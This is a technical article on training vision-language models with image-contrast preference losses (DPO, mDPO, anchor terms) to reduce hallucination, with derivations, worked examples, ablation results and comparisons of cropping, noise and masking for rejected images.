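# Training vision-language models to prefer the same answer under the true image over an altered one

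## Why preference training can leave the image unused

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Most such models combine an image encoder with a language model that was first trained on text alone. They tend to hallucinate, which means giving fluent answers that mention things the image does not show. Developers commonly use preference training to reduce hallucination. They collect pairs of answers to the same question about the same image, mark the better answer in each pair, and tune the model to make the better answers more probable relative to the worse ones.

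In many preference datasets, the better answer is recognizable from its wording, so a model can learn the preference without getting any better at using the image. Since 2024, several groups have tried to fix this by adding pairs in which the question and answer stay the same and only the image changes. They train the model to give the answer a higher score under the true image than under an altered one. Why this might work depends on what the ordinary training loss rewards.

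### From answer probabilities to the DPO loss

A model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the image $m$, the question $q$ and the tokens so far. The probability of a whole answer $y$ is the product of these steps, which Nam and Jeong (2026), in *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, write for a model with parameters $\theta$ as

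$$\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid m,q,y_{<t}).$$

Nothing in the formula makes $m$ matter. A model that assigned the same probabilities under every image would still satisfy it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on these probabilities. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it for text-only models, to replace a two-stage procedure in which developers fitted a separate reward model to human choices and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. Both procedures can rest on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns scores into choice probabilities. If answer $y_w$ has reward $r_w$ and answer $y_l$ has reward $r_l$, a judge picks $y_w$ with probability

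$$p(y_w\succ y_l)=\frac{e^{r_w}}{e^{r_w}+e^{r_l}}=\sigma(r_w-r_l),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Only the difference counts. Equal rewards give a coin toss, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

In the older procedure, reinforcement learning maximized the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the starting model, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A constant $\beta$ set the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues solved that problem on paper and then turned the solution around, so that the reward can be read off the probabilities of the best model for it. With an image added to the input, this implicit reward is

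$$\hat r_\theta(m,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)},$$

up to a normalizing sum, the partition function, which is the same for both answers to one image and question and so drops out of their difference. At the start of training the two models are identical and every implicit reward is zero. The constant $\beta$ works as an exchange rate: the smaller it is, the further the model has to move from the reference to earn the same reward.

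Putting implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and taking the negative logarithm gives the DPO loss on a response pair, meaning two answers, one preferred, to the same image and question:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m,q,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(m,q,y_l)\big).$$

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Each update pushes the log-probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. Pairs with a large positive margin therefore have little further effect on the model.

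### How wording alone can lower the loss

To find the image's share of the margin, one can compare the model's probabilities with those it assigns when it receives the question and no image. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, define what the image adds to an answer as $\ell_\theta(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)-\log\pi_\theta(y\mid q)$. The model's preference between two answers then splits in two:

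$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid m,q)}=\underbrace{\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid q)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid q)}}_{\Delta_{\text{text}}}+\underbrace{\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_\theta(y_l)}_{\Delta_{\text{image}}}.$$

The text part is the preference the model would have with no picture at all. The image part is what the picture adds to that preference. Feng and colleagues write the split for the trained model alone; DPO's margin also involves the reference model, so the same quantities for the reference have to come off:

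$$\text{margin}=\beta\big(\Delta_{\text{text}}^{\theta}-\Delta_{\text{text}}^{\text{ref}}\big)+\beta\big(\Delta_{\text{image}}^{\theta}-\Delta_{\text{image}}^{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The loss depends only on the sum of the text part and the image part. If $\beta=0.1$, a usual value, and training shifts the text part by 20 while leaving the image part unchanged, the margin goes from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13. For answers of a hundred tokens, that shift is only 0.2 per token. Shifting the text part by 30 and the image part by minus 10 produces the same loss, although the image then separates the two answers less than it did before training. The larger margin also reduces the update weight, $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, from 0.50 to 0.12. Once the model has separated a pair by its wording, less than a quarter of that pair's initial weight remains for learning from the image.

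The split is an arithmetic identity, so it holds whatever values are used for the text-only probabilities. The sizes of the two parts may well depend on whether the image is left out, blanked or masked. A large text part is not necessarily a defect, since some of what makes an answer better is its wording. In medicine, the text part also includes base rates, which are legitimate evidence. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train models to read microscope slides of tissue, and they want to measure that prior and keep it. But they object that under DPO, two answers scored on the same slide are "still separated by the question's prior", so the loss can fall even if the model has extracted nothing from the tissue.

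### The tests behind the numbers

Only experiments can show whether preference training in practice teaches a model to choose answers by their wording, without using the image. Most of the evidence consists of scores on a few hallucination tests.

- MMHalBench has 96 image-question pairs of eight types. GPT-4 grades each answer from 0 to 6, grades below 3 count as hallucinations, and papers give the mean grade and the hallucination rate.
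- Object HalBench asks for detailed image descriptions, usually 300 of them, and yields two CHAIR scores: CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, the share of descriptions that mention an absent object, and CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, the share of mentioned objects that are absent.
- AMBER, in its generative part, asks for descriptions of about 1,000 images. It has its own CHAIR score, a coverage score for how many of the annotated objects a description mentions, a hallucination rate, and a "cognition" score for invented objects of a kind that people also tend to imagine.
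- HallusionBench poses yes-or-no questions about charts, maps, illusions and other figures, often in an original and an edited version. Its aAcc score is the share of all questions that the model gets right.

The first three scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. Chen and Li (2026) point out in *Language Bias in LVLMs* that the MMHalBench grader compares answers with reference text and never examines the image, and that CHAIR matches object words against a list. In one of their examples, a correct description of a kitchen loses marks for mentioning a stove and a bottle that are clearly visible in the photo but missing from the list. CHAIR also misses errors about color, position or action.

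### Training with the images taken out

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) motivate training with altered images by an experiment on Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model. They tuned it on 10,000 preference pairs, once with ordinary DPO and once after removing every image from the training data. The version tuned without images did about as well on MMHalBench as the other, or slightly better, so this test detected no benefit from including images in training. Both effects were small, though. Ordinary DPO raised the model's grade only from 2.11 to 2.28, on a test of 96 questions. The experiment also doesn't show how far either version relied on the picture when answering, because the images were removed only from training and not from the test.

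A larger body of evidence shows how much of the preference signal is in the text. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on three public collections of preference pairs and measured how often the models picked the better answer on held-out pairs from the same collection. One of the three, POVID, comes from *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4V created the rejected answers by inserting errors into correct ones.

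| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| no | no | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| yes | no | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Removing the images at both stages lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average. Length explains only a little of this, because text-only accuracy stayed high after Li and colleagues balanced the lengths of better and worse answers. When the same image-trained models judged pairs from another collection, their average accuracy fell from 91.4% to 68.1%. It was 39.5 points lower on the pairs that a text-only model got wrong than on those the text-only model got right. Some of that gap may exist because those pairs are harder, but a gap this large would be unlikely if the reward depended mainly on the image. These were separate reward models trained with a Bradley-Terry loss. The results show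 that the text shortcut was available in data that people also use for DPO, but they do not establish whether models trained with DPO learn it.

Chen and Li studied DPO itself, training on RLHF-V and logging how far each answer's log-probability rose above the reference model's, both with the image present and with the question alone. For preferred answers, the rise was larger with the question alone. This means $\ell(y_w)$ fell, so the image supported the preferred answer less after training than before. The image part also depends on the rejected answer, so this result settles only half of it. Their recipe also included an anchor term, an added loss that pushes the preferred answer's implicit reward above zero. Better wording can satisfy that term as easily as better vision can.

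They then added a penalty on the text-only gain while keeping the data fixed. For LLaVA-v1.5-7B, an open model that much of this research uses, the MMHalBench grade rose from 2.42 to 2.91 and the hallucination rate fell from 54% to 43%. Human annotators who checked 100 descriptions per model found 155 errors before preference training, 137 after DPO and 83 with the penalty. DPO had reduced the number of invented objects but added errors in nearly every other category, such as attributes and counts, roughly as one would expect if the model had learned the style of careful answers.

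The problem seems smaller in a newer model. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the gain with the image exceeded the text-only gain by a wider margin, and the penalty raised the MMHalBench grade only from 2.98 to 3.07. Both grades are below the 3.28 that the model scored before any of this training. The problem also has causes other than preference training. Zhang and colleagues asked 17 models the same question about cancer spread on 129 lymph-node slides, with a blank image, the whole slide, or the expert-marked lesion. Most of the models gave identical predictions in all three conditions, even though they had been trained in quite different ways.

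### Holding the answer fixed and changing the image

For a photo of a dog and the question "What is in the picture?", a response pair might consist of the preferred answer "a brown dog on a sofa" and the rejected answer "a black cat on a sofa". A model can lower the DPO loss on this pair by making dog answers more probable whatever the image shows. An image pair keeps the question and the preferred answer but adds a second photo, the rejected image, which shows the same room without the dog. The model is then trained to give the answer a higher implicit reward under the first photo than under the second.

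Suppose training raises the log-probability of the dog answer by 10 under both the photo with the dog and the photo of the empty sofa. The margin between the two responses improves, but the difference between the photos is still zero. If the log-probability instead rises by 10 under the dog photo and by 2 under the empty sofa, the difference is 8. Only this second kind of change lowers the added loss, because whatever the model has learned about the question and answer alone contributes equally under both photos and cancels. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as making the image the only variable. The formula is DPO's with two images in place of two answers, though *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) argues that a residual term then fails to cancel.

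The training objective guarantees only that the model responds to some difference between the two images, which need not be the dog. If the rejected image were covered in grey speckle, the model could satisfy the objective by learning to detect speckle.

### Altered images that only supply a bad answer

Several methods that distort or regenerate images are easy to confuse with training on image pairs. They use the altered image to obtain an answer, and the preference is still between answers.

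The clearest case is NaPO, the method in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025). It masks the whole image so that the model answers from learned associations. For example, when asked whether the bear in a masked photo of a polar bear is white, the model answers that it is brown. NaPO pairs this answer, as the rejected response, with a correct one. Some answers given without the image are correct, as "brown" would be for a photo of a brown bear, so NaPO adjusts its loss to reduce the influence of these mislabeled pairs. *BTS* (2026) also uses the model's answer without the image as the rejected response, but drops any pair in which that answer equals or contains the reference answer.

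Nam and Jeong generate new images instead of corrupting the original. Their method, ViPSy, has the model caption a photo several times, turns the captions into synthetic pictures, and uses a second model to identify objects that appear in both the original and the synthetic pictures. Using these objects as a cue, the first model writes several candidate answers, and the second model picks the best and worst grounded. DPO then trains the first model on these two answers with the original photo as the only image and without the cue.

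POVID changes both the image and the answer. In its second stage, Zhou and colleagues add noise to the photo until the model relies on associations. After "a knife and", for example, it gives "fork" a higher probability than "plate", even though the photo shows a plate. The loss scores this rejected answer under the noisy photo and the preferred answer under the clean one. Because the answers differ, the text part of the margin does not cancel as it does when only the image changes.

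In NaPO's and ViPSy's pairs, both answers are paired with the same photo, and the earlier split applies unchanged. A model could lower the loss on NaPO's pairs by making its own blind guesses less probable, whatever the photo shows. Such pairs can still help. NaPO's developers report improvements of about 19% on a test of language bias over ordinary DPO on the original data. Tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on ViPSy's pairs cut its hallucinated responses on AMBER from 36.8% to 9.6%, and raised its scores from 46.8% to 48.1% on HallusionBench and from 23.3% to 30.6% on MMVP, a test of visual detail. A model can lower the loss without using the image, but it doesn't have to, and better response pairs alone can improve these scores a lot. A gain over plain DPO is therefore weak evidence for training on image pairs unless both runs used the same response pairs.

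## Writing the image-contrast term and adding it to the loss

Wang and colleagues introduced mDPO in 2024, and several later methods for training on image pairs build on it. The mDPO loss adds an image-contrast term and an anchor term to the ordinary DPO loss. The image-contrast term trains on image pairs, and the anchor term keeps the preferred answer's reward under the true image from falling.

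### The image-contrast term

From here on, $m_w$ is the true image and $m_l$ the rejected one. With $\hat r_\theta$ for the implicit reward, as before, the image-contrast term is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\Big(\underbrace{\hat r_\theta(m_w,q,y_w)}_{\text{reward under the true image}}-\underbrace{\hat r_\theta(m_l,q,y_w)}_{\text{reward under the rejected image}}\Big).$$

Papers often call this term CoPO, for conditional preference optimization. It does not include the rejected answer $y_l$. The model takes the fixed answer as input after each image, and the training code sums the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, so the model does not generate any text.

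Call the difference inside the large brackets $u$. Each reward is $\beta$ times a log ratio, so $u$ contains four log-probabilities. Grouping them by model gives

$$u=\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\Big].$$

The first logarithm is the gap between the two images in the trained model, and the second is the same gap in the reference model. Before training the gaps are equal, so $u$ is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.693, for every pair, even one where the starting model already strongly favors the true image. To lower the loss, training has to widen the gap beyond the reference model's. A low loss therefore shows that the answer has become more sensitive to the change of image, but not how sensitive it is in absolute terms. Some of the training effort also goes into pairs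 whose images the model could tell apart from the start.

Feng and colleagues also offer a version without a reference model. It divides each log-probability by the answer's length and penalizes a pair only while the gap per token is below a target $\gamma_m$:

$$\max\Big(0,\;\gamma_m-\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)}{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)}\Big).$$

Here, a pair contributes nothing if the starting model already separates it well enough. This adds a new constant to tune, the target separation, and a value that suits a rejected image with a few missing patches may be far too low for a blank one.

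The gradient of mDPO's term follows from the DPO gradient that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{image}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-u)\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_l,q)\big].$$

A training step moves against this gradient, raising the answer's log-probability under the true image and lowering it under the rejected one, with equal weight. The reference model affects only the factor $\sigma(-u)$, which shrinks as $u$ grows, just as in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor from text-only DPO could cause the language model to degenerate.

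Answer length affects how fast the factor shrinks, because $u$ is a sum over tokens. At $\beta=0.1$, widening the gap by 0.1 per token brings a 200-token description to $u=2$, but a 10-token answer only to $u=0.1$. A single object name can also bring $u$ to 2 on its own if its log-probability drops by 20 under the rejected image, and the rest of the description then receives little further training from that pair.

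The term is also limited in what it can teach the model about choosing between answers. Feng and colleagues show that when the image changes, the preference for $y_w$ over $y_l$ shifts by the change in $\log\pi_\theta(y_w)$ minus the change in $\log\pi_\theta(y_l)$. The image-contrast term enlarges the first change and leaves the second alone. Suppose the answers are "a brown dog" and "a black dog" and the rejected image shows an empty sofa. Training may raise the log-probability of both answers under the dog photo by the same amount. The image-contrast loss then falls, but the model gets no better at telling brown from black. Feng and colleagues treat the change in the rejected answer as secondary, which seems reasonable when the altered part of the image is what makes that answer wrong, and less so otherwise.

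### Two models with the same image-contrast loss

In this example, $\beta=0.1$ and the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −40 under the true image and −42 under the rejected image. The table shows two possible outcomes of training, A and B, and includes a rejected answer so that we can compute all the terms of the loss.

| | Start | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
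| Log-probability of preferred answer, true image | −40 | −38 | −43 |
| Log-probability of preferred answer, rejected image | −42 | −47 | −52 |
| Log-probability of rejected answer, true image | −39 | −41 | −46 |
| Reward of preferred answer, true image | 0 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| Reward of preferred answer, rejected image | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Reward of rejected answer, true image | 0 | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Response loss (DPO) | 0.693 | 0.513 | 0.513 |
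| Image-contrast loss | 0.693 | 0.403 | 0.403 |
| Anchor loss | 0.693 | 0.598 | 0.854 |
| Sum | 2.079 | 1.514 | 1.771 |

In model A, the rewards of the preferred answer are $0.1\times(-38+40)=0.2$ and $0.1\times(-47+42)=-0.5$. Their difference is 0.7, and $-\log\sigma(0.7)=0.403$. The gap between the images has grown from 2 to 9.

Model B has the same gap of 9 and the same loss as model A, but every log-probability is 5 lower, and the preferred answer is only about a twentieth as probable under the true image as it was before training. The response loss is also the same for both models, since it too depends only on a difference between rewards, and only the anchor loss differs.

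### The anchor term

The anchor term looks at one reward on its own, that of the preferred answer under the true image:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(m_w,q,y_w)-\delta\big).$$

The constant $\delta$ is the anchor, and Wang and colleagues set it to 0. With that value the loss is 0.598 for model A and 0.854 for model B.

The anchor term has no hard threshold, although papers usually describe it as forcing the reward above $\delta$. Its gradient is $-\beta\,\sigma(\delta-\hat r)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid m_w,q)$, where $\hat r$ is the reward. The weight $\sigma(\delta-\hat r)$ is 0.57 for model B, 0.5 when the reward equals $\delta$, and 0.45 for model A, whose reward is already above $\delta$. In effect, the term is ordinary supervised training on the preferred answer, with a weight that shrinks as the answer's reward grows.

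The case for an anchor is that DPO can lower the probability of preferred answers during training. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned the vision-language model InternVL3-14B on about 320,000 response pairs and tracked the rewards of both answers. The preferred answer's reward rose briefly and then declined, ending near 2, while the rejected answer's fell to about −25. Nearly all of the final margin of 27 came from making rejected answers less probable. They attribute the decline in the preferred answer's reward to the many tokens the two answers share, including correct object names, because lowering the probability of the rejected answer also lowers the probability of parts of the preferred one. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, also observed that preferred answers lost probability and that this hurt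 later performance.

An image pair should be even more exposed to this, because its two sides share every token of the answer. A short calculation shows when the image-contrast term, used alone, would lower the answer it is meant to support. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the answer's log-probability under the true and rejected images. A small step of plain gradient descent changes the log-probability under the true image by an amount proportional to

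$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l.$$

This is negative whenever $g_l$ points in nearly the same direction as $g_w$ and is somewhat longer. Two similar images with identical text often give gradients in similar directions. The gradient also tends to be longer when the answer is less probable, as it usually is under the rejected image. If the cosine between the gradients is 0.9 and $g_l$ is 20% longer, the change is $1-1.08=-0.08$ in units of $\|g_w\|^2$, and the preferred answer loses probability under its own image. At the start of training, an equally weighted anchor adds $\|g_w\|^2$ and raises the change to $+0.92$. Practical optimizers rescale the gradient, so the exact numbers will differ, but the tendency should remain.

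Huang and colleagues' measurements give weaker support for setting the anchor at zero. Their preferred reward fell from its peak but ended near 2, still above the reference model. At a reward of 2 and $\delta=0$, the anchor's weight is only 0.12, and it would have been smaller at the peak. Slowing that decline would have taken a higher anchor or a different remedy. Their method, ACPO, multiplies the rejected answer's reward by a coefficient that shrinks once the margin reaches a target proportional to the combined length of the two answers. With ACPO, the preferred reward stayed near 10 and the margin reached about 30. On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, the model scored 88.5 before preference training, 86.9 after DPO and 89.2 after ACPO.

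### The full loss and one training step

Wang and colleagues add the three terms with equal weights:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mDPO}}=\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}+\mathcal L_{\text{image}}+\mathcal L_{\text{anchor}}.$$

All three terms raise the log-probability of the preferred answer under the true image. With $\beta=0.1$ and every weight at 0.5, the first update multiplies the gradient of that log-probability by 0.15. It lowers the log-probabilities of the rejected answer and of the preferred answer under the rejected image, each with a coefficient of 0.05. Under DPO alone, the coefficients for raising the preferred answer and lowering the rejected one are both 0.05. Adding the other two terms therefore introduces a second image and also changes the balance between raising and lowering probabilities.

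One training step on one example goes as follows.

1. Take an image, a question, a preferred answer and a rejected answer from the dataset, and make or look up the rejected image.
2. Run the model in training on three inputs: the preferred answer with the true image, the rejected answer with the true image, and the preferred answer with the rejected image. For each, add up the log-probabilities of the answer tokens only.
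3. Run the reference model on the same inputs without storing gradients.
4. Subtract the reference log-probabilities and multiply by $\beta$ to get three rewards.
5. Compute the three losses from these rewards, add them, backpropagate and update the model.

DPO needs four forward passes per example, two through each model. mDPO needs six, and it backpropagates through three sequences instead of two. If the answers are about equally long, the computation per step grows by roughly half. The anchor adds no further passes because it reuses a reward from the other terms.

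Storing the reference log-probabilities before training saves part of this, and the DPO trainer in EasyDeL, a training library, supports doing so. For image pairs, the saving depends on keeping the rejected images fixed. If the code draws a new random crop every epoch, the stored value belongs to a different image, and the reference model has to run again.

Most of these studies use LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights frozen. The reference model then often needs no second copy in memory, since switching off the added matrices restores the starting model. Yang and colleagues, however, first fine-tune the added matrices on corrected answers and then start preference training from the result. In a setup like theirs, switching the matrices off would restore the model from before fine-tuning, which is the wrong reference.

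For their main experiments, Wang and colleagues used 10,000 preference pairs from Silkie, a dataset judged by GPT-4V, and made each rejected image by cropping the original. They trained for 3 epochs with a batch size of 32, a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a LoRA rank of 64 and the anchor at 0. Yang and colleagues also kept $\beta$ at 0.1, the batch size at 32 and the anchor at 0, but they trained on 4,800 samples for 4 epochs at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. They gave the image-contrast term a weight of 0.2, compared with 1.0 for the anchor, and masked 30% of the pixels to make the rejected image. To direct training toward the sentences where the image matters most, their image-contrast term also weights tokens in corrected answers according to whether GPT-4V had attributed a sentence's error to misreading the image.

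The usual value of $\beta$ may not suit every task. In *Hallucination Reduction for LLM-Based Audio Understanding via Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, Cosgrove, Grace and Wang (2026) applied the same three-term loss to Qwen2-Audio-7B, a model that answers questions about sound recordings. They used a silenced recording in place of the rejected image. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions was 64.4% at $\beta=0.05$, 69.4% at 0.10, 71.4% at 0.20 and 70.0% at 0.25. The model's answers are single letters, so the change in log-probability can't build up over many tokens as it does in a description.

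### What each term contributes

Wang and colleagues trained Bunny-v1.0-3B with and without each added term. Yang and colleagues did the same with LLaVA-1.5 at two sizes, and counted how often the model got stuck repeating a phrase or sentence in its 1,004 AMBER descriptions.

| Terms in the loss | Bunny-3B, MMHalBench grade | LLaVA-7B, AMBER hallucination rate | LLaVA-13B, AMBER hallucination rate | LLaVA-7B, repetition | LLaVA-13B, repetition |
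|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response | 2.28 | 16.2% | 16.7% | 15.1% | 15.9% |
| Response and anchor | 2.36 | 15.4% | 16.9% | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| Response and image contrast | 2.50 | 13.2% | 13.5% | 6.7% | 4.6% |
| All three | 2.96 | 11.6% | 12.8% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

The image-contrast term helps more than the anchor in every column. On its own, the anchor has almost no effect on Bunny and no consistent effect on LLaVA. The anchor is close to extra supervised training on the preferred answers, so mDPO's gain is unlikely to come only from more training on those answers.

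For Bunny, the anchor alone adds 0.08 to the grade and the image-contrast term alone adds 0.22, but together they add 0.68. The gradients suggest why. A model can lower the image-contrast loss by making the answer less probable under both images, as long as the probability falls further under the rejected one, as happened in model B. It can lower the anchor loss by making the answer more probable under every image. To lower both losses, the model has to raise the answer's probability under the true image and raise it less, or lower it, under the rejected image.

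It is unclear how much of the extra 0.38 is real. If grades on the 96 MMHalBench questions have a standard deviation of about 2, each mean grade has a standard error of 0.2, and a comparison that combines four such means has a standard error of about 0.4. The true figure is probably lower because all four models answered the same questions, but chance could still account for much of the excess. AMBER shows a smaller effect in the same direction. The two terms together cut the hallucination rate by 4.6 points at 7B, compared with 3.8 for the sum of their separate reductions, and by 3.9 points at 13B, compared with 3.0. Those differences are also within the noise of a test on about a thousand images.

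The repetition counts are better evidence that the terms work together. At 7B, adding both cuts repetition by 14.5 points, while their separate effects add up to 7.8. At 13B the figures are 15.1 and 10.1. Differences this large are unlikely to come from sampling noise in the test, although they could still vary between training runs. The counts don't entirely fit the account above, however. If the repetition came only from preferred answers losing probability, the anchor alone should have reduced it, but adding only the anchor slightly increased repetition in both models.

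Repetition may also distort the other scores. When Yang and colleagues removed the image-contrast term from the 7B model, the share of Object HalBench descriptions that mentioned an absent object rose only from 13.0% to 14.7%, but the share of object mentions that were wrong more than doubled, from 4.3% to 9.9%. A few descriptions that repeat the same absent object many times could produce this pattern. Counting repetitions in future ablations would help show whether a change in the share of wrong mentions reflects a change in vision.

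The anchor had a larger effect in other experiments. *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* anchors the preferred answers in a method where each of two images has its own correct answer. Removing the anchors lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's MMHalBench grade from 2.89 to 2.39 and raised its hallucination rate from 42.7% to 59.4%, slightly worse than the 56.2% before any of this training. However, the model scored higher without the anchors on MMStar, a general test of visual ability (36.2 against 34.8).

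In Cosgrove and colleagues' audio model, the anchor mattered most. Training with the full loss raised accuracy on their validation questions from 56.0% to 71.4%. Accuracy was 70.4% without the response term, 68.9% without the contrast between recordings and 64.0% without the anchor. The answer format probably explains part of the anchor's large effect. When the answer is one letter out of four, raising the correct letter's probability takes probability away from the others, so the anchor also does much of what the response term is meant to do. A long description has countless alternatives, and raising its probability does little to rule out any particular wrong one, so the audio result is a poor guide to how much an anchor will help a model that writes descriptions.

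Wang and colleagues also tried anchoring other rewards in the loss besides the preferred answer's, but this brought little further improvement. That is unsurprising for the rejected answer if the aim is to keep its reward low, because in Huang and colleagues' run DPO had already driven that reward to −25 without an anchor.

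## Making the rejected image by cropping, adding noise or masking

Most methods make the rejected image by damaging the original. Wang and colleagues require the rejected image to differ enough from the original that the preferred answer no longer fits, but otherwise to resemble it, so that telling the two apart takes some effort. For the photo of a brown dog on a sofa, the same room without the dog meets both requirements. A tighter crop of the dog on the sofa fails the first, because the answer is still correct. A black rectangle fails the second, because the model can tell it from the photo without recognizing anything in either.

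### How each operation works

The simplest operations need only a few lines of code:

- A random crop cuts out a rectangle at a random position and usually enlarges it to the original size. Its main setting is the share of the area it keeps.
- Rotation turns the image by a random angle, 10 to 80 degrees in the studies below.
- Blacking out sets every red, green and blue value to 0.
- A random mask hides a fixed share of the image, and a targeted mask hides the parts that matter for the answer.

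Noise takes more explaining. The usual recipe comes from diffusion models, image generators that learn to undo noise. It adds a little random noise to the image $T$ times, and the $T$ small steps collapse into one formula:

$$m_l=\sqrt{a_T}\,m_w+\sqrt{1-a_T}\,\varepsilon,\qquad a_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-b_t).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is pure noise and $b_t$ sets how much noise step $t$ adds. Papers tend to report $T$, but the damage also depends on the schedule of $b_t$. In a common schedule, $b_t$ rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. The weight of the original image, $\sqrt{a_T}$, is then 0.63 after 300 steps, 0.28 after 500 and 0.08 after 700. If each $b_t$ were a quarter as large, the weight after 500 steps would be 0.73. Someone who copies $T$ from a paper but uses a different schedule may therefore alter the image far more or far less than the paper did.

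### What "crop 0–20%" means

mDPO's default rejected image is a random crop of 0–20% of the original. The phrase could mean that the crop keeps up to 20% of the image or that it removes up to 20%, and later descriptions don't settle it. Feng and colleagues describe mDPO's rejected image as "completely uninformative", which fits neither reading well. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *PaMi-VDPO*, a study of video models, repeat the ambiguity by describing their own crop as "randomly cropping less than 20% of the frame".

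mDPO's crop much more likely keeps 0–20% of the image than removes 0–20%. A square crop placed at random in a square image includes the center 21% of the time if it keeps 10% of the area, 65% of the time if it keeps 20%, and always if it keeps 25% or more. If mDPO's crop keeps 0–20%, it misses the center about three times in four, and many rejected images lose their main subject, since main subjects tend to sit near the middle. If it removes 0–20%, the center always survives and the answer would nearly always still fit, so it would be strange for such pairs to give the best results.

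In mDPO's comparison, crops of 0–20% beat crops of 20–50%. This means that crops preserving less of the original image worked better if the percentages are shares kept, but worse if they are shares removed. Anyone reproducing mDPO should take the crop range from the trainer code in luka-group's *Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization (mDPO)* (2024), since the README gives only the command that starts training.

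### Comparisons on image descriptions

Three groups varied the rejected image while keeping the rest of their method fixed. Wang and colleagues did this for mDPO. Fu, Huangfu and colleagues (2025) did it for *CHiP*, which combines the image-contrast term with response losses at several levels of detail. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did it for MFPO, the method in *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment*. MFPO uses mDPO's three terms and trains on easy examples before hard ones. CHiP and MFPO both used RLHF-V for training.

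The table gives the share of Object HalBench descriptions that mention an object not in the image, so lower is better. The columns differ in model, data and loss, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

| Rejected image | mDPO, Bunny-3B | CHiP, LLaVA-1.6-7B | MFPO, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image-contrast term | – | 9.2% | 21.9% |
| Random other image | 40.7% | 10.9% | – |
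| Black | – | 9.4% | – |
| Rotation | – | 7.8% | – |
| MoCo v2 augmentation | 32.3% | – | – |
| Crop, 20–50% | 33.7% | – | – |
| Crop, 0–20% | 27.0% | – | – |
| Crop, share not given | – | 5.8% | – |
| Noise on the whole image | – | 4.9% | 21.7% |
| Noise on a random 20% | – | – | 16.5% |
| Noise on key regions | – | – | 13.4% |

MoCo v2, a method for training image encoders, combines cropping, color changes, blur and flipping to produce two views that the encoder should treat as the same image. This augmentation is therefore an odd source of rejected images, but it still did better than a random photo.

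Fu and colleagues conclude from the CHiP column that rejected images work better when they resemble the original. Noise and cropping keep much of the scene and scored best, while black and random images keep none of it. Noise and cropping differ by only about three descriptions out of 300, which is too few to show which is better. Black and random images did no better on this test than leaving out the image-contrast term (first row). The MMHalBench grade was also lower with black images (2.4) than without the term (2.7).

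Rotation doesn't fit the similarity account well, because it keeps most of the content but still did worse than cropping. Fu and colleagues suggest that rotating the image changes the visual tokens, the pieces into which the model's encoder divides it. A simpler explanation is that the answer usually still fits the rotated image, as when a dog is tilted by 40 degrees, so the model can lower the loss only by responding to the tilt.

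Fu and colleagues found the lowest hallucination rates with $T=500$ noise steps. They reason that fewer steps leave the two images too alike for the preference to mean much, and that more steps make the noisy image too easy to spot. Jiang and colleagues also found 500 steps best when they added noise to whole images.

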